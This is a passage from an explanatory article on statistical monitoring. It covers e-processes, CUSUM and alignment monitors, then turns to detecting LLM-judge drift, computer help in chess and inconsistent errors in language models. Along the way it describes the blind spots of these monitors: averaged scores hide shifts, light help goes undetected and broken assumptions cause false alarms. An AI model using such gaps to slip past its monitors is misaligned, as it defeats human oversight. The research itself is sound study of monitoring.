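*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all their wealth on each observation. Each bet specifies a payoff factor for every possible outcome, and it is fair if the expected factor is at most 1 under every distribution that the reference allows. With fair bets, the bettor can't expect to make money if the reference is correct, but well-chosen ones make their wealth grow exponentially if it is wrong. The monitor raises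 an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. In the three-action example, the payoff factors are the values of q/p in the first table.

Kurečka and colleagues give the example of an agent walking along a line in a wind. The model allows a move to the right to succeed between 65% and 85% of the time, but with the wind behind it the agent succeeds 95% of the time. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip is fair under the model, because its expected factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the real wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step, so the wealth reaches 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, after about 67 steps. A riskier bet multiplies wealth by 1/0.85 after a success and by 0 after a slip. Its expected factor in the wind is higher, at 1.12, but the first slip leaves the bettor with nothing left to bet.

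A monitor that doesn't know which bet is best can divide its initial stake among several. If it splits the stake equally among ten guesses about the robot's new behaviour and one of them is right, its wealth is always at least a tenth of what it would have been with the whole stake on the right bet. Making up a factor of ten takes ln 10 / 0.030, or about 77 more decisions. That is a modest delay given that the monitor doesn't have to know in advance which guess is right, though the bets may all work poorly if all ten guesses are far off.

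### Changes that come later

In the example so far, the robot misbehaves from its first decision. More often, a robot behaves normally for a long time and then changes, for example after a software update. The plain likelihood ratio is slow to detect such a change. Normal behaviour lowers the logarithm of the ratio by about 0.014 per decision, so after 10,000 normal decisions it is about −140. If the robot then starts to follow q, the logarithm has to rise from −140 to the alarm threshold, which takes about 4,800 further decisions.

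E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure of 1954, or CUSUM, removes the credit. Whenever the ratio falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1 before applying the next factor:

Cₙ = max(Cₙ₋₁, 1) × q(aₙ)/p(aₙ).

The monitor adds up the evidence on a log scale and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so a long record of good behaviour cannot offset later evidence of a departure.

The guarantee is weaker, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alarm. Its designer therefore controls the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the trade-off between stopping the process unnecessarily and reacting late. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) recounts Lorden's 1971 result that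 setting the CUSUM threshold for the log total at the logarithm of the desired run length is enough to achieve that run length. For a run length of 10,000 decisions, the threshold is 9.2, and detection takes about 306 decisions.

According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden proved that when p and q are both correct, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in the limit of very rare false alarms, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by the same criterion. The worst case covers every possible time of change and every possible history before it.

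*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the idea to references that are sets of policies. Its monitor starts a new e-process at every step and tracks either the largest of them, which gives a version of CUSUM, or their sum. The sum is a bettor's total wealth. Each new e-process adds one unit of money, so after n steps the bettor has put in n units. The bets are fair, so the expected wealth at the alarm is at most the expected number of steps until then. The wealth at the alarm is at least 1/α, which guarantees that the expected number of steps is also at least 1/α.

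Shin and colleagues tried this on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the average margin before any improvement was −1 or worse. With a run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James rejoined the team.

A designer can also meet the stricter guarantee, a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, by giving later restarts smaller stakes so that they total at most one unit. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. If the restart at decision j gets a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)), the three options compare as follows for a change after 10,000 normal decisions.

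| Method | Promise about false alarms | Approximate delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio from the first decision, threshold 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one | 4,800 decisions |
| CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 decisions before one, on average | 306 decisions |
| Restarts with shrinking stakes, threshold 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one | 770 decisions |

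The CUSUM guarantee is probably better for a robot whose human operator can check an alarm in five minutes. If an alarm shuts down a hospital's deliveries, the stricter guarantee may justify the longer wait for detection. The stricter guarantee has another drawback when the reference is only that behaviour stays the same, without specifying what that behaviour is. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) points out that such a monitor may never raise an alarm, so its average delay is not meaningful and designers should instead bound the delay with high probability.

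Monitors of language models rarely have a formula for normal behaviour. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a calibration set of examples from before the change. At each step, the bettor proposes a feature that may have changed, such as a concept suggested by a language model, and the payoff depends on how far the new observation exceeds the calibration average on that feature. The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, although 30 examples were enough in the experiments. The bettor must also choose the feature without looking at the calibration set. A related method, E-valuator, tests scores of a language-model agent's steps, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that calibration weakens E-valuator's guarantee too.

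### The alignment monitor

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor estimates how well a model predicts a system, rather than testing for a particular change. They call this alignment monitoring. "Alignment" here means the model's fit to the system, so a perfectly aligned model of a trespassing robot would predict its trespasses. It does not mean an AI system's agreement with human intentions.

The estimate relies on a scoring rule, which grades each forecast against what happened. One such rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and 1 if that outcome occurred, or 0 if it didn't. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. At β = 1, the reference scores 0.15 when the robot takes the direct route, 1.07 when it takes the detour and 1.60 when it trespasses. Henzinger and colleagues also use the spherical score, which is minus the forecast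 probability of the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Both rules are proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

The monitor reports the average score so far, plus or minus

ε = [√(2.13 N g + 1.76 r² g²) + 1.33 r g] / t, with g = 2 ln(π ln N / √6) + ln(2/δ).

Here t is the number of observations, r is the range of the scores, N is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the running average before it, and δ is the permitted probability of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval covers the true average expected score at every time step simultaneously. Its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t. The calculation assumes only that the scores are bounded and that the system's distribution at each step is settled before the forecast, so the system can change over time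 and depend on its own past.

This generality makes the monitor slow to detect a rare action. The reference's expected Brier score would be 0.395 if the reference were right, but it is 0.414 against the robot that follows q. With δ = 0.01, the interval takes about 15,000 decisions to exclude 0.395, roughly a hundred times as many as the likelihood-ratio rule. The comparison is a little unfair because the likelihood ratio uses q. But the monitor is also slow because most of the score comes from the choice between the direct route and the detour rather than the rare action.

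Henzinger and colleagues' weighted version addresses this by letting the user decide which forecasts and outcomes matter. In one of their examples, where the model implies that the system can never leave a certain safe set of states, they give transitions out of that set a weight of 1 and all others 0.05. Giving the restricted area a weight of 1 and the two permitted routes 0.05 would likewise cut the robot's 15,000 decisions to about 3,000. In another example, a model of bank lending is accurate about who gets a loan but wrong about who applies. The unweighted monitor detects the mismatch, while the weighted one, which tests only the lending decisions, correctly detects none.

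A third version, the differential monitor, estimates the difference between two models' scores, which helps because a score of 0.41 means little without a comparison. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight Markov chains from a standard benchmark, comparing the true model of each chain with a version they had corrupted. When they inverted the transition probabilities, so that likely moves became unlikely, the monitor ranked the true model above the corrupted one after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they only added random noise, it took 71 to 105 observations on five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 steps on the other three. Those three noisy models may have been too close to the true ones for the difference to matter.

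Kurečka and colleagues found a more serious limitation. Suppose the agent on the windy line tries to move left and right equally often. The model predicts that each intended move will succeed 75% of the time, but the true rates are 95% to the right and 55% to the left, which average to 75%. A monitor that receives only the probability the model gave to each observed outcome, and not the outcome itself, can't detect the wind however long it runs. A robot that trespasses more than expected in one building and less in another could go undetected in the same way.

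Letting the monitor use the agent's position when it bets solves the problem. In a version where the agent chooses left 90% of the time, an ideal bettor that knows the wind would raise the alarm after about 130 steps. A monitor that uses positions took about 350 steps, and one based on scores took about 1,200. One that learns every transition separately took about 2,100, because it has to learn the same wind again in every cell. In a larger test on more than 210,000 simulated runs with a faulty model, Kurečka and colleagues' general-purpose monitor, which doesn't use positions, missed 5.0% of the runs. The score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the one that learns transitions separately missed 21.5%. They counted only runs in which a monitor that knew the true system had raised an alarm.

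### False alarms in practice

Companies often use one language model to judge the output of another, and an update to the judge can look like a change in the product. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) compared three detectors on this problem. Li had the judge score items from a fixed, human-rated set at regular intervals and tracked the gap between its scores and the human ratings. The tests used 60 streams of 1,200 items from each of two datasets, one of assistant replies and one of summaries.

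The first detector was a z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated after every new observation. The second was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold that Li calibrated on separate unchanged streams. The third was an e-process with a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%. The last column below shows how often each detected a real switch to a newer, slightly more lenient judge.

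| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams (replies, summaries) | Detection of the lenient judge (replies, summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

When the z-test worked, its median delay on the replies was 130 items, compared with 498 for the e-process. But in 16 of the 60 reply streams with a change, it raised an alarm before the change happened, which is too often for anyone to rely on it for long.

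A result from two months later seems to contradict this one. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a test martingale to monitor a system that forecasts time series such as electricity use and the weather, and corrects its forecasts as it goes. They tracked the size of the system's errors. With a threshold for α = 0.05, the monitor should have raised an alarm in at most about 7 of 135 runs on untampered data, but it raised one in all 135. Han and Qu then ran the CUSUM and sum versions of Shin and colleagues' e-detectors on the same records, and both raised an alarm in every run, even at a threshold of 100,000.

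Real data can drift, so some of these alarms may have been correct, but two control experiments show that drift isn't the main explanation. When Han and Qu fed the monitor independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the program worked as intended. When they ran the whole forecasting system on artificial data with no drift, the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs.

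The exchangeability assumption failed. Scores are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged, as is true of independent draws from one distribution. The forecasting system's errors were not exchangeable, because the system learned from each error and so influenced the next one. In the runs on real data, successive forecasts also shared 95 of their 96 time steps. A run of large errors was therefore normal for this system, but the martingale counted it as strong evidence of change. Ville's inequality still holds, but it did not apply here because the bets were not fair under the reference.

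The false alarms were harmful because each one triggered an automatic correction. During one disturbance in the weather data, the corrections made one forecasting model's error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor.

Li's e-process avoided the problem by design. The program drew each item at random from the fixed set, so an unchanged judge had the right expected score regardless of earlier results. Someone monitoring an agent in ordinary use usually can't select its inputs this way. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists reasons why exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models: users adapt to earlier answers, the documents a model retrieves change, and its tools create feedback loops.

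However, a monitor with a reference policy doesn't need exchangeability. Kurečka and colleagues stress that their bets test the model's prediction for the next step given everything that has happened so far. If that prediction is right, the bets are fair no matter how strongly one step depends on another. The reference policy therefore has to describe the dependence correctly.

A CUSUM monitor that assumes independent decisions can raise false alarms about the delivery robot. Suppose the robot's normal trespasses come in pairs, because a robot that slips into the restricted area usually has to cross it again to get out. The overall rate is still 0.18%. With a threshold of 100, the monitor will multiply its ratio by 11.1 twice in a row, which gives 122, and raise an alarm at every pair. This produces a false alarm about every 1,100 decisions, even though the robot hasn't changed. Including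 the robot's location in the state fixes the problem, because the reference then predicts the second crossing.

Han and Qu recommend publishing any claim of validity with the number of alarms on clean data and a control run of the actual program over its full working period. For an agent, the natural clean data are trusted runs that were not used to fit the reference. If a CUSUM monitor meant to average 10,000 decisions between false alarms raises twenty alarms in 10,000 decisions from these runs, the reference does not describe normal behaviour correctly, and raising the threshold is unlikely to fix the problem. In Han and Qu's replay, raising the threshold to 10,000 still left a median of 320 alarms per run for the sum version, where a valid reference would have produced about five at most.

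## A worked case: detecting computer help in chess

Chess officials have better data than most monitors. A chess engine can put a value on every legal move, and large collections of recorded games show how people of each strength choose among those moves. Engines also give players a clear reason to cheat. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master who designed the main detection method, told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022) that ordinary code on a phone can now beat any human player. For a strong player, advice on one or two critical moves may be enough to win.

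The engine's preferred move stands in for the optimum, and the reference policy is a model of how an honest player of a given rating chooses moves. The specification is the rulebook, which forbids help from devices or other people. A player who copies an engine plays closer to the optimum while breaking the rules, so officials look for someone who makes too few mistakes for their rating.

### Regan's model of a fallible player

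Elo ratings measure chess players' strength from their results. Masters start at about 2200, Magnus Carlsen is above 2800, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 75% of the game points. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) wanted to measure strength from the moves themselves. For each legal move i, they take the loss δᵢ, the engine's value for its top move minus its value for move i, in pawns. They compress large losses because a five-pawn blunder is hardly more likely to lose the game than a two-pawn one. From a level position, a loss of x pawns counts as ln(1 + x).

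The model then gives each move a weight and turns the weights into probabilities:

yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)ᶜ), pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ).

Here p₀ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's top move, and a computer finds the value of p₀ that makes all the probabilities sum to one. The parameter s is the player's sensitivity to small differences in value, with a lower s meaning greater sensitivity. The parameter c is the player's consistency, and a higher c makes large errors rarer.

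If pᵢ were p₀ multiplied by yᵢ, with c = 1, this would be a Boltzmann policy with β = 1/s. Regan tried multiplicative models of this kind, but according to the slides of *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024), they grossly underestimate how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while the version with powers underestimates it only slightly.

Take a level position with three legal moves. The first keeps the balance, the second loses a tenth of a pawn and the third loses a whole pawn. With Regan and Haworth's fitted parameters for two ratings, the model predicts:

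| Move | Rated 2700 (s = 0.080, c = 0.513) | Rated 1600 (s = 0.168, c = 0.436) |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 68.1% | 61.3% |
| Loses 0.1 pawns | 31.8% | 34.3% |
| Loses 1 pawn | 0.04% | 4.4% |

The grandmaster finds the best move only seven percentage points more often than the club player but loses the pawn about 120 times less often. The rate of finding the engine's choice also varies little in real games. For players rated 2700, the model predicted that 56.2% of moves would match, and 56.3% did. For players rated 1600, the figures were 44.0% and 42.9%. Counting matches therefore measures skill only roughly, and the official method combines it with two other tests. One also accepts any move that the engine rates equal to its first choice, and the other uses the average scaled loss.

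The two parameters can also distinguish playing styles. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first at Montreal in 1979. Karpov's moves gave a lower s, which fits his reputation for exploiting tiny advantages, and Tal's gave a higher c, which fits his reputation for surviving wild complications. The estimates from that one tournament are rough, though. Regan puts Karpov's level at 2625, give or take 155 points, and Tal's at 2730, give or take 185.

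### A z-score by hand

To test a player, the monitor adds up the predicted chances of matching the engine and compares the sum with the actual number of matches. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the statistic as

z = (M − Σ rᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)),

where M is the number of matches and rᵢ is the chance that an honest player with this rating would choose the engine's top move in position i. The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of matches if the moves are independent. Here is an invented record of 100 positions:

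| Positions | Chance of a match in each | Expected matches | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 obvious | 95% | 19 | 0.95 |
| 50 ordinary | 60% | 30 | 12.00 |
| 30 hard | 30% | 9 | 6.30 |
| All 100 | | 58 | 19.25 |

The standard deviation is √19.25 = 4.39. A player with 67 matches is 9 above the expected number, so z = 9/4.39 = 2.05, which is consistent with a good tournament. With 76 matches, z is 4.1, just above the threshold of about 4 at which Turk and Polson say the system raises a flag in practice.

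Successive moves often belong to one plan, so they are not independent, and the true spread is wider than the formula implies. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* therefore lowers each z-score by 10–15%, which would reduce the 4.1 to between 3.5 and 3.7. Regan sets and checks the correction with millions of resampling trials, some of them on "Frankenstein Players", Regan's term in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024).

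The predicted chances of matching the engine matter as much as the number of matches. Regan told The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, about a game by Hans Niemann, a young grandmaster whom many suspected of cheating at the time. Niemann matched the engine on 71% of the moves, about 10 percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually does. But the game offered many standout moves, and the model projected 69%. Regan concluded that Niemann had simply played well.

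### How much depends on the position

Anderson and colleagues studied blunders in solved endgames because an engine's values are only estimates, and an engine may prefer one of two moves that lead to the same result. They measured a position's danger by the share of legal moves that are blunders. An increase of 0.2 in this share raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did, a gap so large that a player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200.

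A very simple model of noisy choice reproduces the overall pattern. If a player is k times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, and a fraction f of the moves are blunders, then

P(blunder) = f / (f + k(1 − f)).

The best fit was k ≈ 15 for the amateurs and k ≈ 100 for the top tournament players. The formula gives the top players an error rate of 8.3% in positions where 90% of the possible moves are blunders, and the amateurs a rate of 2.8% where only 30% are. An official who compared raw error rates across these two kinds of position would rank the amateurs higher.

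Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict individual blunders in a sample with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves. Predictions based on difficulty alone were correct 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the remaining time. Adding ratings and time to difficulty brought no improvement. When the researchers held the exact position fixed, predictions based on ratings alone were correct 62% of the time. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which nobody has explained.

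Thinking time can mislead anyone looking for suspicious moves. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, presumably because they think longest when they don't know what to do. Regan found a similar effect in the 2024 Candidates tournaments, the qualifying events for the world championship matches. The players' average rating was 2627, and they performed close to it over all their moves. On moves that took them no more than five seconds, they performed at well over 3000, a level no human has reached. On moves that took at least ten minutes, they performed at about 2200. Selecting only the fast moves would therefore make honest grandmasters appear superhuman.

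### Screening 100,000 players

A high z-score is weaker evidence of computer help when it is the highest of many. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) or its screeners can examine events with about 100,000 player entries a year. If every player were honest and the z-scores followed the bell curve, the expected number above each threshold would be 100,000 times the area under the curve beyond that threshold.

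| Threshold | Share of honest players above it | Expected innocent flags in 100,000 | Use in FIDE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 | Can support other evidence |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,600 | 3.2 | None |
| 4.25 | 1 in 93,500 | 1.1 | Enough alone for online chess |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | Enough alone for chess in person |

The last column comes from FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which approve only Regan's method. A player who passes one of the two highest thresholds is presumed to have cheated, and has to rebut that presumption if FIDE brings a case. At a threshold of 4, the chance of flagging at least one innocent player in a year is about 96%.

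These figures depend heavily on the estimated standard deviation. If the true value is 10% larger than estimated, a reported 5.00 should be about 4.55, and innocent players will exceed the threshold nearly ten times as often.

Regan tests for computer help in two stages, which *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025) describes for tournament officials. A quick screening test scores every player on a scale based on the number of heads in 100 coin flips, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. It adjusts for the player's rating but not for the particular positions. In 2023 it gave a score of 75, five standard deviations above average, to a player rated in the 1400s who finished the event with only 4 points out of 9. The full test takes hours of computing per game because it models every position. Most often it shows that the player had unusually clear-cut choices, and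 the z-score falls, frequently into the normal range.

The probability that a flagged player cheated also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online. Among 100,000 players in person, the higher estimate gives 20 cheaters. If all 20 reached z = 4, about three innocent players would also reach it by chance, so the odds that a flagged player had cheated would be roughly 6 to 1. Among 100,000 online players, the same assumptions would flag 2,000 cheaters and about three innocent players.

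But not all cheats reach the threshold, and a test that misses more of them also gives weaker evidence against the players it flags. If the test catches only 10% of cheats, then under Bayes' rule the online odds of 600 to 1 fall to about 60 to 1. Regan argues that they stay at 600 to 1, since the innocent player would also be less likely to get a high score. But the bell curve fixes the rate of innocent flags at z = 4, however many cheats the test misses.

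Picking out a striking record after the event is worse than screening, because nobody has counted the other records that could have been picked. Turk and Polson recount the case of Hikaru Nakamura, who scored 45.5 points out of 46 in online blitz in 2023. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, publicly suggested that the streak was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. The site Chess.com had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. In July 2026 FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about other players, including David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. The commission ruled on the harm of linking named people to cheating without proper verification. It did not judge Kramnik's statistical methods, which it had seen only in part.

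### Too few mistakes, or too many

A monitor that only counted errors would rate an engine user as the least suspicious player. Regan's test checks whether a player matches the engine more often than expected. Matching it less often than expected can also be a sign of cheating, because FIDE's definition includes sandbagging, which means deliberately playing badly to lower one's rating and enter a later event with an advantage. In the 100-position example, a player with only 40 matches has z = −4.1.

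Checking both sides at a threshold of 4 doubles the expected number of innocent players flagged among 100,000, from 3.2 to 6.3. Raising the threshold to about 4.16 brings the number back down, so adding the second check has little downside.

The same applies to the delivery robot, which at β = 1 should take the direct route in 73% of its decisions. Under that model, the probability of thirty direct choices in a row is about 1 in 12,600. Such a run is good performance, but it shows that the model no longer describes the robot. Perhaps an update has improved its planning, or someone is steering it by remote control.

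Unexpected accuracy often has an innocent cause of this kind. Young players can improve faster than their ratings, and the gap grew when the pandemic froze ratings. Regan estimates that teenagers gained about 15 points a month during that period, or some 130 points after eight or nine months. That is worth about two extra engine matches per 100 moves. In a nine-game event with 200 relevant moves, such a lag adds only about 0.6 to z. Over 300 online games with 30 relevant moves each, it adds about 4.3, enough to make an honest player look like a cheat. The surplus of matches grows in proportion to the number of moves, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the same error in the reference produces stronger false evidence of cheating as more moves are included.

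### Good moves in the wrong places

A player's total number of matches can be normal even when the results at each level of difficulty are not. Suppose a player in the 100-position example matches the engine in 19 of the obvious positions, 20 of the ordinary ones and 19 of the hard ones. The total is 58, exactly as predicted, so z is zero. But the model expects only 9 matches in the hard positions, so z there is 4.0, and in the ordinary positions it is −2.9. Someone who consults an engine when the game gets difficult and plays a little carelessly otherwise might produce this pattern.

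Turk and Polson prove that shuffling the move qualities and engine matches among the positions leaves the average loss, the number of matches and Regan's z-score unchanged. These measures therefore lose the information about which positions the good moves and matches came from. An official could recover some of it by testing hard and easy positions separately, if the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the results.

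Turk and Polson instead keep the whole sequence. They treat a game as a path through a space with four coordinates: time, the complexity of the position, the quality of the move, and the running count of engine matches. From the path they compute signed areas, which are part of a mathematical summary called the path signature. The most useful one links complexity c and quality q:

A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁).

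In a four-move example, complexity is 0, 1, 0, 0, so only the second position is hard. The player makes one especially good move, with quality 1, and three with quality 0. Average quality is the same wherever the good move falls, but A is −½ if that move comes just before the hard position, +½ if it comes just after, and zero if it comes at the hard position or on the last move.

They tested the idea on simulated games only. Each game has 40 moves. An honest player's moves get worse as complexity rises, while an assisted player's moves get better one move after complexity rises. With θ as the strength of the help,

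qₜ = −(1 − θ)cₜ + 1.4θcₜ₋₁ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. Turk and Polson kept the overall rates of engine matches comparable. They used 800 honest games to learn the normal range of six signed areas, then ran 400 matches of up to 60 games at each level of help. An e-process with a false-alarm limit of 1% gathered the evidence from game to game.

| Help | θ | Matches flagged | Median games to a flag | Games predicted |
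|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | – | – |
| Subtle | 0.15 | 0.8% | – | – |
| Mild | 0.30 | 2.5% | – | – |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 46% | 27 | 158 |
| Blatant | 0.70 | 98% | 14 | 14.7 |

None of the 400 honest matches produced a flag. For blatant help, the usual delay rule predicted the median delay almost exactly. The rule works poorly for moderate help, where it predicts a delay of 158 games, although nearly half of the matches produced a flag within 60. With moderate help, the evidence grows so slowly on average that chance variation between games often determines when it crosses the threshold.

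The monitor detected subtle help only 0.8% of the time, which is below even the false-alarm rate that the test permits. Another simulation varied the number of assisted moves per game, over 40 games of 40 moves each. The monitor had almost no power to detect help on five or fewer moves per game. It caught 15% of players with eight assisted moves, 79% with twelve and all of them with twenty. It would therefore be unlikely to catch a strong player who needs only one or two engine moves to win a game.

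The simulation also assumes the pattern that the test is designed to detect, in which good moves come one move after hard positions. But a real cheat would presumably consult the engine before playing the hard move, and in the four-move example, a good move in the hard position leaves the area at zero. Tests on real games with known assistance would show how often the delay occurs.

Turk and Polson recommend using order and totals together. They compared detectors by how often a randomly chosen assisted game looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 50%. When help was spread evenly over every move, a detector based on totals scored 100% and the signature scored 59%. When the cheat left the totals unchanged but shifted the good moves to hard positions, the totals detector scored 49% and the signature 95%. A detector combining the two scored 99% in the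 first case and 94% in the second. None of these methods detects light help, so Turk and Polson warn officials not to treat the absence of a flag as evidence of innocence.

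## Separating inconsistent errors from consistent ones in language models

Someone who monitors a language model can often restore the exact starting conditions, run the same task again and check whether the model makes the same mistake, whereas a chess official sees each game only once. A coding agent that breaks the same function in all 30 attempts has a different problem from one that breaks something new each time, even if the two fail equally often.

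Suppose two models estimate how long a delivery will take, and the true answer is 10 minutes. The first answers 13 every time, and the second alternates between 7 and 13. Both have an average squared error of 9. This error splits into two parts:

average squared error = (average answer − truth)² + average of (answer − average answer)².

Squared bias comes from error that repeats across attempts, and variance comes from error that changes from attempt to attempt. The first model's error is all bias, so averaging many answers would not correct it. That model may have an outdated map or may be padding its estimates. The second model's error is all variance, which averaging would correct.

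Consistent error suggests a wrong belief or a wrong goal, and scattered error suggests unreliability, but neither pattern is enough to establish the cause. A model that can't solve a problem may fail it in the same way every time, and a guard who deliberately varies the nightly round will look unreliable. Sampling settings also affect how scattered the errors are. At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks its most probable next token, so nearly all the variance between identical runs disappears, even though the model's beliefs and goals haven't changed.

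### The share of error that varies

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask how more capable AI systems will fail. One possibility is that they will competently pursue goals nobody intended. Another is that their failures will resemble industrial accidents, as when an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and the plant melts down. The researchers measured what they call error incoherence:

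error incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance).

It is 0 if the errors are identical in every attempt and 1 if they are all variance.

For multiple-choice questions, they asked the leading commercial models for the probability that each option was correct. They then scored each attempt by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct option. If y puts all its probability on the correct option and f is the forecast from one attempt, the average error splits into two KL divergences:

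average of −ln f(correct) = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f).

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The central forecast f̄ gives each option the geometric mean of its probabilities across attempts, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, if two attempts at a two-option question give the correct option 0.9 and 0.5, f̄ gives it 0.75. The average error is 0.399, of which −ln 0.75 = 0.288 is bias and the remaining 0.112 is variance, so error incoherence is 28%.

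The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights. The experiments date from summer 2025, so the measured levels may not hold for current models. The questions came from GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), and a set about safety-related attitudes such as a wish to avoid shutdown. The models also attempted the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers applied the squared-error split to the pass or fail result of each unit test.

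The researchers drew at least 30 samples for each question or task. When they drew 100 per question from o3-mini, the averages over all questions stabilised after about 30 samples, but the estimates for single questions did not. For GPQA and MMLU, they drew three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. A model that always errs after one set of examples and never after the others will therefore appear inconsistent, even though someone who knew the prompt could predict its behaviour.

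### Longer runs fail less consistently

Hägele and colleagues found that error incoherence rose with the length of the run on every task and for every commercial model they tested, whether they measured length in reasoning text or in actions. They call this their most robust finding.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those above and below the median length. On GPQA, the longer attempts were almost as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error incoherence, and the coding tasks gave a similar result. Instructing the models to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A run that is unusually long for its task is therefore a warning sign of incoherent errors, but a large reasoning budget is not.

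The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for why long runs vary more. Because of the questions rather than the model, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The experiment can't rule this out, so it doesn't establish the cause. A monitor can still use the correlation between length and variation to decide which runs to check first.

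Variance can also build up over a run when nothing corrects it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes many failures of tool-using agents to small random errors in choosing tools, which compound as the task goes on. In 22.5% of the model-task pairs on the benchmark it draws on, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so it could do the task but not reliably.

One way to reduce inconsistent errors is to average several attempts. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias didn't change, as theory predicts. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error incoherence from 75% to 23%. This works for exam answers, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as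 deleting a database.

Consistency is also an imperfect guide to correctness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models on 200 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different action sequences per question, while Llama 3.1 70B was the least consistent, averaging 4.2. Agents were generally right more often on questions where they behaved consistently, but easy questions produce both consistency and correct answers. Among easy questions, the accuracy gap between those with consistent and inconsistent behavior was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and about zero for Claude, which rarely got them wrong. Some agents also repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

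### Mixed results on model size

The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models had lower error incoherence on the easier questions but higher error incoherence on the hardest ones. On those hardest questions, the larger models still performed better because both bias and variance fell, but variance fell more slowly. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's error incoherence did not rise in this way on MMLU.

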